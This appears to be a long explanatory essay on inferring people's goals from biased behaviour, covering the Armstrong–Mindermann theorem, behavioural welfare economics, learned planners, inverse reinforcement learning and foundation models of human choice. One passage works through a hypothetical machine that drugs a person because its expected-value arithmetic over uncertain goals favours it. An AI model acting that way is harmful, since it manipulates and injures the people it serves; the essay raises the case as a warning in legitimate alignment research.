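2. A program that outputs π can easily turn it into any of the top three rows of the table. For the top row, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, then adds a planner that picks the highest reward. So each of these decompositions has a complexity of at most K(π) plus a few bits.
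3. Putting the two together, each of the three is at most c bits longer than any decomposition that fits the behaviour, where c is the total length of the extra instructions. This includes the simplest decomposition, so all three lie within c bits of the minimum.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these three decompositions degenerate. Their proof depends on the programming language, which they call c-reasonable if none of the conversions, including one that reverses the signs, ever adds more than c bits. In most ordinary languages c should be small, because picking the highest reward takes only a short loop. But the result would fail in a language invented so that the single character 0 stands for the true planner and reward function. Nobody has found an accepted definition of a reasonable language, so the proof is conditional on choosing one.

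Under the same condition, they prove that a sensible decomposition is about as complex as its mirror image. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the reversed pair produces the same behaviour. For the bottom row of the table, the mirror image is a person who dislikes abstaining, picks the worse option all day, and snacks at night regardless. Changing both signs adds only a few bits to the description, and changing them again restores the original, so neither pair's shortest description can be more than c bits longer than the other's.

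Two explanations that are "about as complex" can still differ greatly in probability. Under the simplicity prior, a difference of 10 bits makes the simpler one 1,024 times as probable as the other, and 100 bits makes it about 10^30 times as probable. The critical reviewer for NIPS noted that the constant in the submitted version could be large, and that the number of equally simple explanations grows exponentially with it. A simplicity prior may therefore still favour a goal over its opposite, or the reverse, but the proof shows that any such preference comes from details of the programming language, which have nothing to do with the person.

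Other measures of simplicity fail in similar ways. If we count only the complexity of the reward function, the reflex explanation is simplest, because its rewards are all zero. If we count only the complexity of the planner, a planner that picks the highest reward is hard to beat. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalizing programs that run slowly, but the reflex explanation takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The other two are slower because the planner has to check every action, but a small addition to the program lets it recognise this special case and skip the search. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex doesn't work either, because an explanation could combine the reflex explanation in half of the states with the perfectly rational one in the rest.

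### Are sensible explanations more complicated?

The degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than these, so a simplicity prior would favour the wrong answer. This is a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of a sensible explanation, and finding that definition would itself solve most of the problem.

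The main argument is that a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour has to contain a lot of information about their mistakes. In a well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A planner, the model of how a person's goals lead to actions, has to capture this anchoring bias, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for each person. An explanation in which the person is perfectly rational needs none of this detail, because their regret is always zero.

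The conjecture also requires this information to go beyond the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what was a mistake. They cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same actions in systematically different ways. They add that philosophers have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for extracting goals from behaviour, which they regard as suggestive but not proof.

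The NIPS reviewer first objected that the submitted paper assumed this extra complexity without justifying it, then found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. But the argument from disagreement is incomplete, because if people disagree about which explanation is sensible, there may be many sensible ones, and one might be fairly simple. The negative result doesn't depend on the conjecture, though. Even if a sensible explanation were as simple as the degenerate ones, the simplicity prior would still give us no reliable reason to choose it over them or over its mirror image.

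### Is there a goal underneath the biases?

All of this assumes that a person has a planner and a reward function. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) questions that assumption. It criticises economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would choose with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. The paper argues that these economists picture a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

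In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money, while others were given the mug and then asked how much they would sell it for. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. The gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from it which figure is wrong. Suppose one person had both valuations and a machine sold their mug for $5. They would gain $1.88 by the first valuation and lose $2.12 by the second, so we can't say whether the machine helped them.

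Someone with perfect reasoning, self-control and information may still have no stable preference to uncover. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, and every piece of published information. He now knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if those facts don't determine which is better overall, he makes no error of reasoning by still taking whichever is more prominent.

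Their criticism also applies to many models of particular biases. One method they discuss is meant to help a doctor choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor fits a model of distorted probabilities to the patient's earlier answers about hypothetical treatments, then replaces the distorted probabilities with the true ones. But people who overreact to a 1 percent risk have usually been told that it is 1 percent, and would say so if asked. They choose as if they had the wrong probability in mind, but this doesn't show that they reasoned with it.

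Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, customers who pay more than they have to are presumably making an error. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account of preferences they criticise, replied to their paper. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they acknowledged that he doesn't fully share the approach they attack.

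We can also call a choice a mistake without assuming an inner agent that has worked out the right one. If the snacker cares about health, knows that the snacks are harmful and regrets nearly every one, then abstaining fits better with the rest of what this person thinks and wants. But this approach only helps when most of a person's attitudes favour the same choice, as the snacker's seem to and Joe's do not.

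The danger is that a machine will find a goal whether or not the person has one. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that some planner and reward function fit Joe's behaviour perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that he has a preference between cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest interpretation called regularisation. An economist who models where unemployed people live may have to assign each person one home, although some have two and others have none. This makes the model usable but doesn't reveal the person's true home. An inferred reward function could be useful in the same way.

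### What people say, and what happens in their brains

Asking people what they want does not get around the theorem, because speaking is also an action, and a complete policy already includes how the person would answer every question. The snacker's statement "I wish I didn't do this" adds a column to the table, and each of the degenerate explanations can account for it. To learn anything from the statement, the machine has to assume that people know what they want and say so honestly.

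That assumption is often reasonable. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid people to report which rules of consistency they wanted their decisions to follow. The same people then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke those rules. Many revised their choices to fit. In a shorter online experiment, such mistakes correlated with response times and measures of cognitive ability. This suggests that some inconsistent choices are mistakes by people's own standards, and it gives a machine evidence to look for besides the choices themselves.

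But a revised choice isn't necessarily right. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his choices between gambles violated his theory of rational decisions. He first preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He then preferred a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. After rewriting the gambles as a draw of numbered lottery tickets, he kept his first choice and reversed the second. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this reflection led him to the uniquely correct answer. He could also have become consistent by reversing the first choice instead. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can depend on something as trivial as the order of the questions.

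Looking inside the brain might reveal more, because the theorem covers only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls a bet from her opponent, Bob, who is betting very confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action.

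If the player were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 percent, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 percent. But we would be inferring what the variables stand for from their names, and brains don't have labelled variables. We would first have to establish which brain activity represents a belief about winning and which represents a wish to win. We could also watch the player in other hands, for example when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we already make many assumptions about how people behave.

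### Normative assumptions

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and which people didn't learn from observation alone. Such an assumption might concern the reward function (people rarely want to be ill) or the planner (people tend to regret their mistakes). The argument resembles David Hume's claim that facts about what is the case cannot by themselves establish what ought to be.

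The theorem is informative even though it allows absurd planners, because behaviour alone can't rule them out. For example, the snacker could be a bundle of reflexes without desires. If the snacker buys less chocolate when the price rises, we can add a reflex about prices to the planner. We reject this explanation because we believe that people want things, and that belief is already a normative assumption, though a very weak one.

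Even after absurd planners are excluded, different explanations can fit the same behaviour. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. Perhaps this person would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it. Or perhaps they would want heroin if they tried it, and not trying it is their mistake. Both explanations fit the behaviour and treat the person as having desires and making an ordinary kind of error, but a machine would try to help in very different ways depending on which one it accepted.

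Stronger assumptions narrow the choice further. Skalse and Abate showed that a machine can recover the best policy if it assumes that a person's most frequent action is always the best one, but this assumption fails for anyone who usually gives in to temptation. Other researchers assume that people act close to optimally, or that the machine knows their rewards in some tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions will be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data.

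Some of the necessary assumptions concern the machine's own influence on the person. A complete policy includes what a person would do after seeing manipulative advertising or taking a mind-altering drug. One explanation of the drugged behaviour is that the drug overrode the person's goals. Another is that the person was rational throughout and wanted something different once drugged. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and even a small probability of the second can be dangerous. Suppose the machine gives it a probability of 1 percent. Without the drug, the person gets a value of 0.5. With the drug, they pursue something very easy to achieve, which would be worth 1 if they really wanted it, while the value by their ordinary goals falls only to 0.499. The expected value of giving the drug is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499, or about 0.504, which is more than 0.5, so the machine gives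 it to them.

### How economists judge welfare from inconsistent choices

Economists have had to make such assumptions explicit because they evaluate policies by how well people get what they want. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin) explains that economists traditionally observe what people choose and assume that they are completely rational, which amounts to always choosing the top row of the table above. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes how researchers increasingly model people's welfare together with the causes of their unwise decisions, which is much the same task as inferring a reward function and a planner.

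Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options directly from choices instead of looking for a hidden goal. Their rule ranks option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If someone would take a mug over $2 and would also refuse to sell it for $2, the mug ranks above $2. If the same person would take $5 over the mug but would refuse to sell it for $5, the rule gives no ranking. The rule never ranks options in a circle, and Bernheim and Rangel show that no other rule produces more rankings without overruling some choice.

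In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends this approach by arguing that it needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. Because the approach defines welfare by choice, there is no hidden objective to infer, and the theorem about decompositions isn't a problem for it. But the rule can't identify a mistake that someone makes every time. If the graduate student from the first section always starts papers too late, the rule ranks starting late above starting early. It also doesn't rank many options that people choose between inconsistently. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon. For a worker whose choice depends on the hour, the rule doesn't rank apples against chocolate bars.

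To reach more conclusions, Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices that people made when they couldn't pay attention, process information properly or carry out their intentions. If we discard the snacker's choices at night because of weak self-control, only the daytime choices remain, and abstaining ranks first. If we instead discard the daytime choices because the person is too cautious by day, snacking ranks first. Although the rule is neutral, deciding which choices to discard is a normative assumption.

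In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) are willing to overrule choices they regard as mistakes, meaning actions the person would not have taken with a full understanding of the possible consequences. Infante and colleagues explain that Kőszegi and Rabin's method uses bets to find out what people believe. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and someone is indifferent between winning $10 if the next flip is heads and winning $8 if it is tails. If they care only about money, and value such small sums in proportion to the amount, they must believe that tails has a probability of 10/18, or 56 percent. The true probability is 50 percent, so the bets reveal a mistaken belief. With the correct belief, this person would prefer the bet on heads, which is worth $5 on average, to the bet on tails, which is worth $4.

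The method can detect an error that a person makes consistently, which Bernheim and Rangel's rule can't. But it assumes that nobody enjoys betting on tails for its own sake. Someone who does would make the same choices without any mistaken belief, and the correction would make them worse off.

*A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes that people stop making mistakes once they have experienced the options. This is plausible for a new flavour of ice cream, but it would also mean counting a new heroin user's craving as evidence of what they had wanted all along.

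### Separating preferences from beliefs

Even economists who assume that people plan perfectly can't read preferences directly from choices, because choices also depend on beliefs. Someone may carry an umbrella because they hate getting wet or because they overestimate the chance of rain. Rawat and Rust show how large the problem is by counting unknowns. If there are |S| states and |A| actions, a policy provides |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. The discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what follows each action have

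1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|² × |A|

unknown numbers between them. With two states and two actions, this makes 11 unknowns and only 2 numbers to infer them from.

A trivial solution also fits any behaviour. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Someone who snacks nine nights in ten then gets a reward of −0.11 for snacking and −2.30 for abstaining, and a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 reproduces their behaviour exactly. Like the top row of the table, this solution just rewrites the behaviour as a goal.

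Economists usually rule out such solutions with two assumptions. One is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The other is an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward the researcher already knows. If the discount factor is also known, all the other rewards can be determined exactly. In a recent study of people who read serialised fiction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the value of quitting to zero and estimated the value of reading on relative to it. Rawat and Rust warn that the choice of anchor matters. If the anchor is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly, but the estimated rewards will be wrong, and its predictions of what people would do after a change may be wrong too.

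The assumption of rational expectations is just as hard to check, and it rules out all mistaken beliefs, including the planning fallacy. Rawat and Rust note that the newer IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the environment, make the same assumption implicitly.

If researchers know what people want, they can instead infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. Anderson and colleagues did this in 2025 with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win each game when they serve. They set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, placed some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, and inferred how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They concluded that players serve suboptimally because these beliefs are distorted. The inference works because the rules of tennis provide a goal that hardly anyone would dispute,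 which few decisions outside sport have. Rawat and Rust also report that relatively little work has examined how to tell whether people choose badly because of irrational beliefs or because they can't work out the best action.

Even when many reward functions fit the data, certain predictions about how people would respond to a change are the same for all of them, as Kalouptsidi and colleagues showed in 2021. Researchers can also test a model in new situations. Todd and Wolpin estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Such a test can expose a reward function that fits only in the old environment. But reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the predictions unchanged in every environment, so no such test can distinguish a goal from its opposite.

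## Learning the bias from data

A machine can't separate people's goals from their biases using behaviour alone, so it needs some assumptions even when it learns the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tested how well a machine could learn biases with only a few assumptions, without specifying a particular bias in advance. They assumed that people plan in a consistent way, and either that people plan fairly well or that the machine already knows their goals in some cases.

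### Assumptions in place of a list of biases

In their notation, the planner D turns a reward function r into a policy π using a world model w, which covers the states, the actions, what follows each action and the number of steps:

π = D(w, r)

The machine sees the person's policy in many tasks. It knows w for each task and has to infer r.

Every version of the method assumes that the person uses the same planner in similar tasks. Otherwise, nothing the machine learned about the person's errors in one task would help in the next. Shah told Filan that he couldn't define this assumption formally, because a planner could contain a separate rule for every task and still count as one planner. In practice, the researchers use one neural network for all the tasks and rely on its tendency to learn simple rules. They call the assumption strong, since people probably have different rules of thumb,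 and therefore different biases, for different kinds of task.

Assuming a shared planner still doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, in which the person wants the opposite of what their choices suggest and always chooses wrongly. To rule it out, Shah and colleagues assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine is given the person's reward function for some of the tasks.

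Researchers rarely know exactly what someone wants, but Filan suggested that they could come close by paying people in lottery tickets. For a person who maximises expected utility, two tickets are exactly twice as good as one, which isn't generally true of money. However, someone who misjudges small probabilities may not value tickets this way, so the method works only for people without this common bias.

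### The two algorithms

In both algorithms the planner is a value iteration network, a neural network structured to imitate repeated calculation of the Bellman equation. One layer calculates the value of each move from the values of the neighbouring squares, another selects the highest value, and the network repeats this ten times. The weights determine how the network plans, so changing them can introduce a bias. The machine can adjust the weights, the rewards or both in small steps, so that the predicted action probabilities better match the person's actions.

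If the machine knows the rewards in some tasks, it works in two stages:

1. It keeps the known rewards fixed and adjusts the planner until it predicts what the person does in those tasks.
2. It freezes the planner, biases included, and adjusts the rewards in the remaining tasks until the planner predicts what the person does there.

If the machine knows none of the rewards, it begins with simulated data:

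1. It generates random tasks with random rewards and computes the best policy for each.
2. It trains the planner to reproduce those policies.
3. It freezes this planner and makes a first guess at the person's rewards, as if the person never erred.
4. It adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

Nothing in the last step forces the planner to stay near the optimal one. The researchers rely on training to stop at a good fit close to where it started. Filan pointed out that the strength of this assumption depends on incidental settings, such as the length of training and the step size. He suggested instead penalising the planner for moving away from the optimal weights, and Shah agreed that this would be easier to control.

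### Results for twelve simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on random 14-by-14 grids with walls, in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. They simulated six kinds of people: optimal planners, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, myopic planners, and planners who were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would go as intended. They also simulated a version of each with added Boltzmann errors, for twelve in all.

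The machine received 8,000 policies from each simulated person. The algorithm with known rewards learned the planner from 7,000 of these and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The algorithm without known rewards used all 8,000, plus 7,000 simulated optimal policies to set its starting point. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network on simulated people who were optimal or Boltzmann-rational, then used it to infer rewards without adjusting it to the actual person.

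They scored each inferred reward function by computing the best policy for it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that policy collected. The first two columns of numbers below are averages of their published results for each simulated person.

| Method | Six people without random error | Six people with random error | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
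| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learn both from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learn both without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, provided they had known rewards or a near-optimal start. Without either, they did about as badly as a random reward function. Shah explained to Filan that a random function earns about zero because good and bad squares roughly balance out in these grids.

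But most of the advantage came from adapting to random error rather than from learning biases. Choosing between the two fixed assumptions based only on whether the person made random errors would have scored 85.7 percent, almost as high as the 86.4 percent from learning with a near-optimal start.

Known rewards did help the machine learn one kind of bias, hyperbolic discounting. For discounters with random error, it scored 98.5 percent with naive ones and 98.8 percent with sophisticated ones, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 percent when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. For the other four people with random error, learning the planner and assuming Boltzmann rationality both averaged about 89 percent. For overconfident people without random error, learning the planner from known rewards scored 82.1 percent, less than the 87.5 percent from assuming they were optimal.

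Shah had expected known rewards to help more than they did. In half of the twelve cases, starting from the assumption that people are near-optimal worked better than using known rewards. The researchers attribute this to the fact that most of their simulated people were close to optimal, which only the algorithm without known rewards took advantage of. They did not test a version that combined the two assumptions.

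The scoring was also fairly lenient. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on whether the machine had found the most valuable square in the grid. A person who reaches that square by a foolish route still reveals where it is, so a machine can score well even if it misinterprets the route. All the people were simulated, and the network received an accurate map of each grid. The network could learn a distorted view of what moves do, but the same distortion had to apply to every grid, so it had no natural way to represent someone who misjudges one situation and not another.

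### Better predictions from the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and checked how often each method predicted the person's next action. The version without a near-optimal start made the best predictions for all twelve people, even though the rewards it inferred were nearly useless. For the optimal person, it was right 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.6 percent for the version with the near-optimal start and 62.0 percent for the version with known rewards.

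A machine that learns both a person's planner and their rewards can predict the person's behavior correctly and still get the rewards wrong, because the planner and the rewards only have to fit each other. For example, if it gives the person's favorite square in a grid a reward of −10 instead of 10 and learns a planner that minimizes reward, its predictions stay correct even after the grid's walls move. But a planner that maximizes reward would avoid that square if given the same rewards.

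The researchers also inferred rewards with an exact planner that assumed no bias. For the optimal person, the inferred rewards earned 98.1 percent of the maximum, the best result of any method, but the planner predicted only 25.7 percent of actions. Guessing at random among the five possible moves would have been right 20 percent of the time. Shah and colleagues note that several moves are often equally good, which makes it hard to predict which one a person will take. A researcher who chose the method that best predicted this person's actions would have picked one whose rewards earned only 2.6 percent of the maximum. Testing the model on new situations, the standard safeguard in machine learning, would not have revealed the mistake.

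### Is approximate planning the real obstacle?

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the bias is "dwarfed by the loss" from using a neural network as the planner. As evidence, they cite the scores for the optimal person, which were 98.1 percent with the exact planner, 86.9 percent with the algorithm that had known rewards, and 86.2 percent with the one that did not. In their results, however, 86.2 percent matches a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn. The algorithm they describe adjusts both together and scored 88.5 percent. With either figure, the neural network scored about 10 points below the exact planner.

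One likely cause is the network's depth. Information about a reward can spread only about ten squares in ten rounds of calculation, while opposite corners of the grid are 26 steps apart. Shah thought the network was too shallow to plan perfectly.

For all six people without random error, planning exactly with a slightly wrong model of the person worked better in these grids than planning approximately with a learned model. The exact planner averaged 95.8 percent for them, about nine points more than either learning method, even though it ignored their biases.

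The result was the opposite for the six people with random error. The exact planner scored 8.7 percent for the Boltzmann-rational person and averaged 48.1 percent across the six. Its average across all twelve people was 71.9 percent, below both learning methods and the simple Boltzmann assumption. The cause seems to be a wrong assumption about noise rather than precise planning, because the neural network that assumed optimal behaviour did equally badly with these six people. Shah and colleagues reported only one exact planner, so we don't know how a learned planner would compare with its fairest competitor, an exact planner with the right amount of noise.

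They recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what researchers already know about human biases. By December 2020, Shah had become more sceptical of the project. He told Filan that he would not bet on the paper mattering for the alignment of advanced AI, and he mostly agreed that the Boltzmann formula is a reasonable model when nothing better is available.

### Many imperfect people with the same goal

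Another way to avoid naming a bias is to limit how much harm it can do. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer a shared reward function from several people, none of whom has to perform the task well. For each person k, the designers declare a bound εₖ on that person's regret. The machine then keeps every reward function r for which

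(best achievable reward under r) − (reward person k collects under r) ≤ εₖ

holds for everyone. Rewards are never negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale. Each new person can only shrink the set of remaining reward functions, never enlarge it.

Kim and colleagues measure what is left by the gap, which is the most that the truly best policy could lose under any reward function still in the set. If the declared bounds are correct, then

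gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

d* is how often the best policy takes each action in each state, d is the same for one person or a weighted mixture of people, and ε is their declared bound, averaged with the same weights. The double bars denote the total difference between d* and d. If that total is 0.05 and ε is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.07. A further theorem requires that for every badly wrong reward function, at least one person's behaviour rules it out, but nobody has to be close to the best policy.

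In the night-time snacker example, which reward functions remain depends heavily on the declared bound. Suppose the true reward is 1 for abstaining and 0 for snacking. Someone who snacks nine nights out of ten loses an average of 0.9 per night. If the designers declare a bound of 0.1, they exclude the true reward function, because the remaining ones all assign abstaining 0.56 or less. If they declare the correct bound of 0.9, they keep the true reward function, but also every other one, including its exact opposite.

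The machine still has to choose one reward function from the set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, choose a central one. They also point out that inferring a reward requires knowing how the person's policy actually depends on that reward. Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that scores the people's behaviour furthest above a much worse baseline, such as acting at random. For the snacker alone, this rule gives snacking a value of 1 and abstaining a value of 0.

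The method works better when people make different mistakes. If someone with the same tastes snacks only one night in ten, and the designers correctly declare a bound of 0.1, this person's behaviour rules out every reward function that values snacking above 0.56. But adding more people who snack nine nights out of ten changes nothing, so a bias that everyone shares stays undetected.

The experiments suited this strength. In a 20-by-20 grid, each simulated person knew how to use one of 20 portals and ignored the other 19. The gap for the machine's chosen reward function fell from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with all 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gave high rewards to whatever most people did. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a language model on five simulated demonstrators who each knew how to use only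 one of five arithmetic tools. The resulting scores ranked a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 75 percent of the time, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

This is progress on recovering a goal from people who all fall short of it, but the method doesn't learn what anyone's bias is. It relies on the declared bounds to separate goals from mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds may not be available in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance. But we can't know how much someone loses by snacking without already knowing a good deal about what they want.

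### Models trained on millions of human choices

Christiano's thought experiment assumed a complete table of what a person would do in any situation. Researchers have since built a rough version of such a table for psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from a description of the experiment and the person's choices so far.

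Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64 percent to the choices of people outside its training data. Models that psychologists had designed for the specific experiments assigned those choices 57 percent, and Centaur predicted better than they did in all but one experiment. It also made good predictions when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a task with two, or tested it on logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training data.

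None of this separates goals from biases. The training rewards Centaur only for predicting the person's response, wise or foolish. If people overreact to small risks, Centaur learns to predict the overreaction, and nothing in the data marks it as a mistake. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's choices is evidence that a model thinks as they do.

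Some critics doubted that such models use the details of the task, because Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the person's past choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this with fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. When they hid what participants saw and the feedback they received, the models lost 76 percent of what they had learned and did worse than chance. So the models use these details and don't only continue a pattern of key presses. Oh and Gobet still conclude that the models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how much a proper theory could still improve.

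More data and larger models don't change what a model is trained to do. Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on new people in familiar experiments, although larger models were clearly better in unfamiliar ones. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. They found that the extra training that turns language models into assistants makes them worse at predicting human choices, especially in tests of reasoning and language. They suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite the human biases a model learned from text. A chatbot used as a stand-in for a person's planner may therefore make too few human errors. Adding a participant's age, nationality, education or clinical diagnosis to the prompt made almost no difference to predictions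 of that individual's choices, so this information didn't help identify which errors a particular person makes.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* introduces Chiron, which predicts behaviour and also estimates 109 psychological traits, including personal values. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report that Chiron predicted individual answers and choices with 50 percent accuracy across 29 areas of behaviour, compared with 39 to 42 percent for leading general-purpose language models. Its trait estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with what people said about themselves. Although a score for someone's values looks more like a goal than a predicted key press does, much of the training for these scores comes from questionnaires, so reading them as goals requires assuming that people know and report what they value. We also can't tell from an impulsiveness score whether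 an impulsive person would rather be different.

### From predictions to goals

A good prediction is enough for some purposes, but Rawat and Rust use the example of Denmark to explain when it isn't. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that economists couldn't predict the effect of a large cut from past behaviour alone. Gillingham and colleagues therefore inferred what car buyers wanted and simulated their choices under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. A model that only summarises behaviour can't support the claim that people would be better off. The economists could make that claim only because they assumed that car buyers act rationally on their preferences.

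Large models of choice can help researchers find better planners to use in such inferences. Oh and Gobet describe work by Peterson and colleagues, who trained a neural network on about 13,000 problems involving risky choices. The network captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed, and it rediscovered the S-shaped curve by which people seem to value gains and losses. But its results don't show whether that curve belongs in the reward function, because losses really hurt more, or in the planner, because people exaggerate how much losses will hurt.

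The Centaur team used their model in a similar way. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted choices better than the strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. In the choices that only Centaur had predicted, people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A rule that blended the two strategies matched Centaur's accuracy and was still simple enough to read.

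That rule describes how people pursue a goal the experimenters gave them, which was to pick the better product. Experiments like this could therefore provide the known-reward tasks that Shah and colleagues' more successful algorithm needs. A machine could learn in the laboratory how people plan, then infer people's goals elsewhere, but only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in both places.

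## Helping someone whose biases must be inferred along the way

A machine that helps someone while still learning what they want can make suggestions and see whether the person takes them, as well as watch what the person does. To learn anything from the answers, it needs a model of how people respond to suggestions, because a biased person may turn down the option they would enjoy most.

### What the first assistance games take as given

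In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine updates its beliefs about the shared reward function r each time the person takes an action a in state s:

P_new(r) ∝ P(a | s, r) × P_old(r)

The middle term is the likelihood. Lazarski and Fisac point out that it comes from the person's whole policy, not only from the observed action. If someone taps a block, the machine needs the probability that they would tap it under each possible goal.

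Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that policy instead of observing it. They turn the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, who chooses an action for the machine and, for each possible goal, an action for the person. As *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes, the solution is optimal only if the person always picks the best action. It is also slow to compute. With five actions for each player and four possible goals, the planner has to consider 5⁴ × 5, or 3,125, combinations at every step.

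Alan Fern and colleagues had proposed a similar model of assistance in 2014. De Peuter and Kaski explain in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) that both models assume the machine knows in advance everything that determines the person's behaviour, including any biases, except the reward function. Designers who know a bias exactly can write it into P(a | s, r), but these models give the machine no way to discover one. Lazarski and Fisac leave clearly suboptimal moves out of their analysis because their model makes such moves exponentially less likely under every goal.

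### A tourist who ignores distant sights

Suppose an assistant is helping a tourist plan a day out. It starts with a 50 percent probability that she enjoys museums, in which case adding one is worth 2 to her, and a 50 percent probability that she dislikes them, in which case adding one is worth −2. It assumes she makes Boltzmann choices with β = 1, so it expects her to accept a museum 88 percent of the time if she enjoys them and 12 percent of the time if she doesn't. The assistant suggests a museum two kilometres from her route, and she says no. Its probability that she enjoys museums falls to 12 percent, and then to 2 percent after she refuses a second distant museum.

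In fact she loves museums, but she never considers anything more than 500 metres from the route she has already sketched. This is a kind of anchoring, in which an early plan has too much influence on later decisions.

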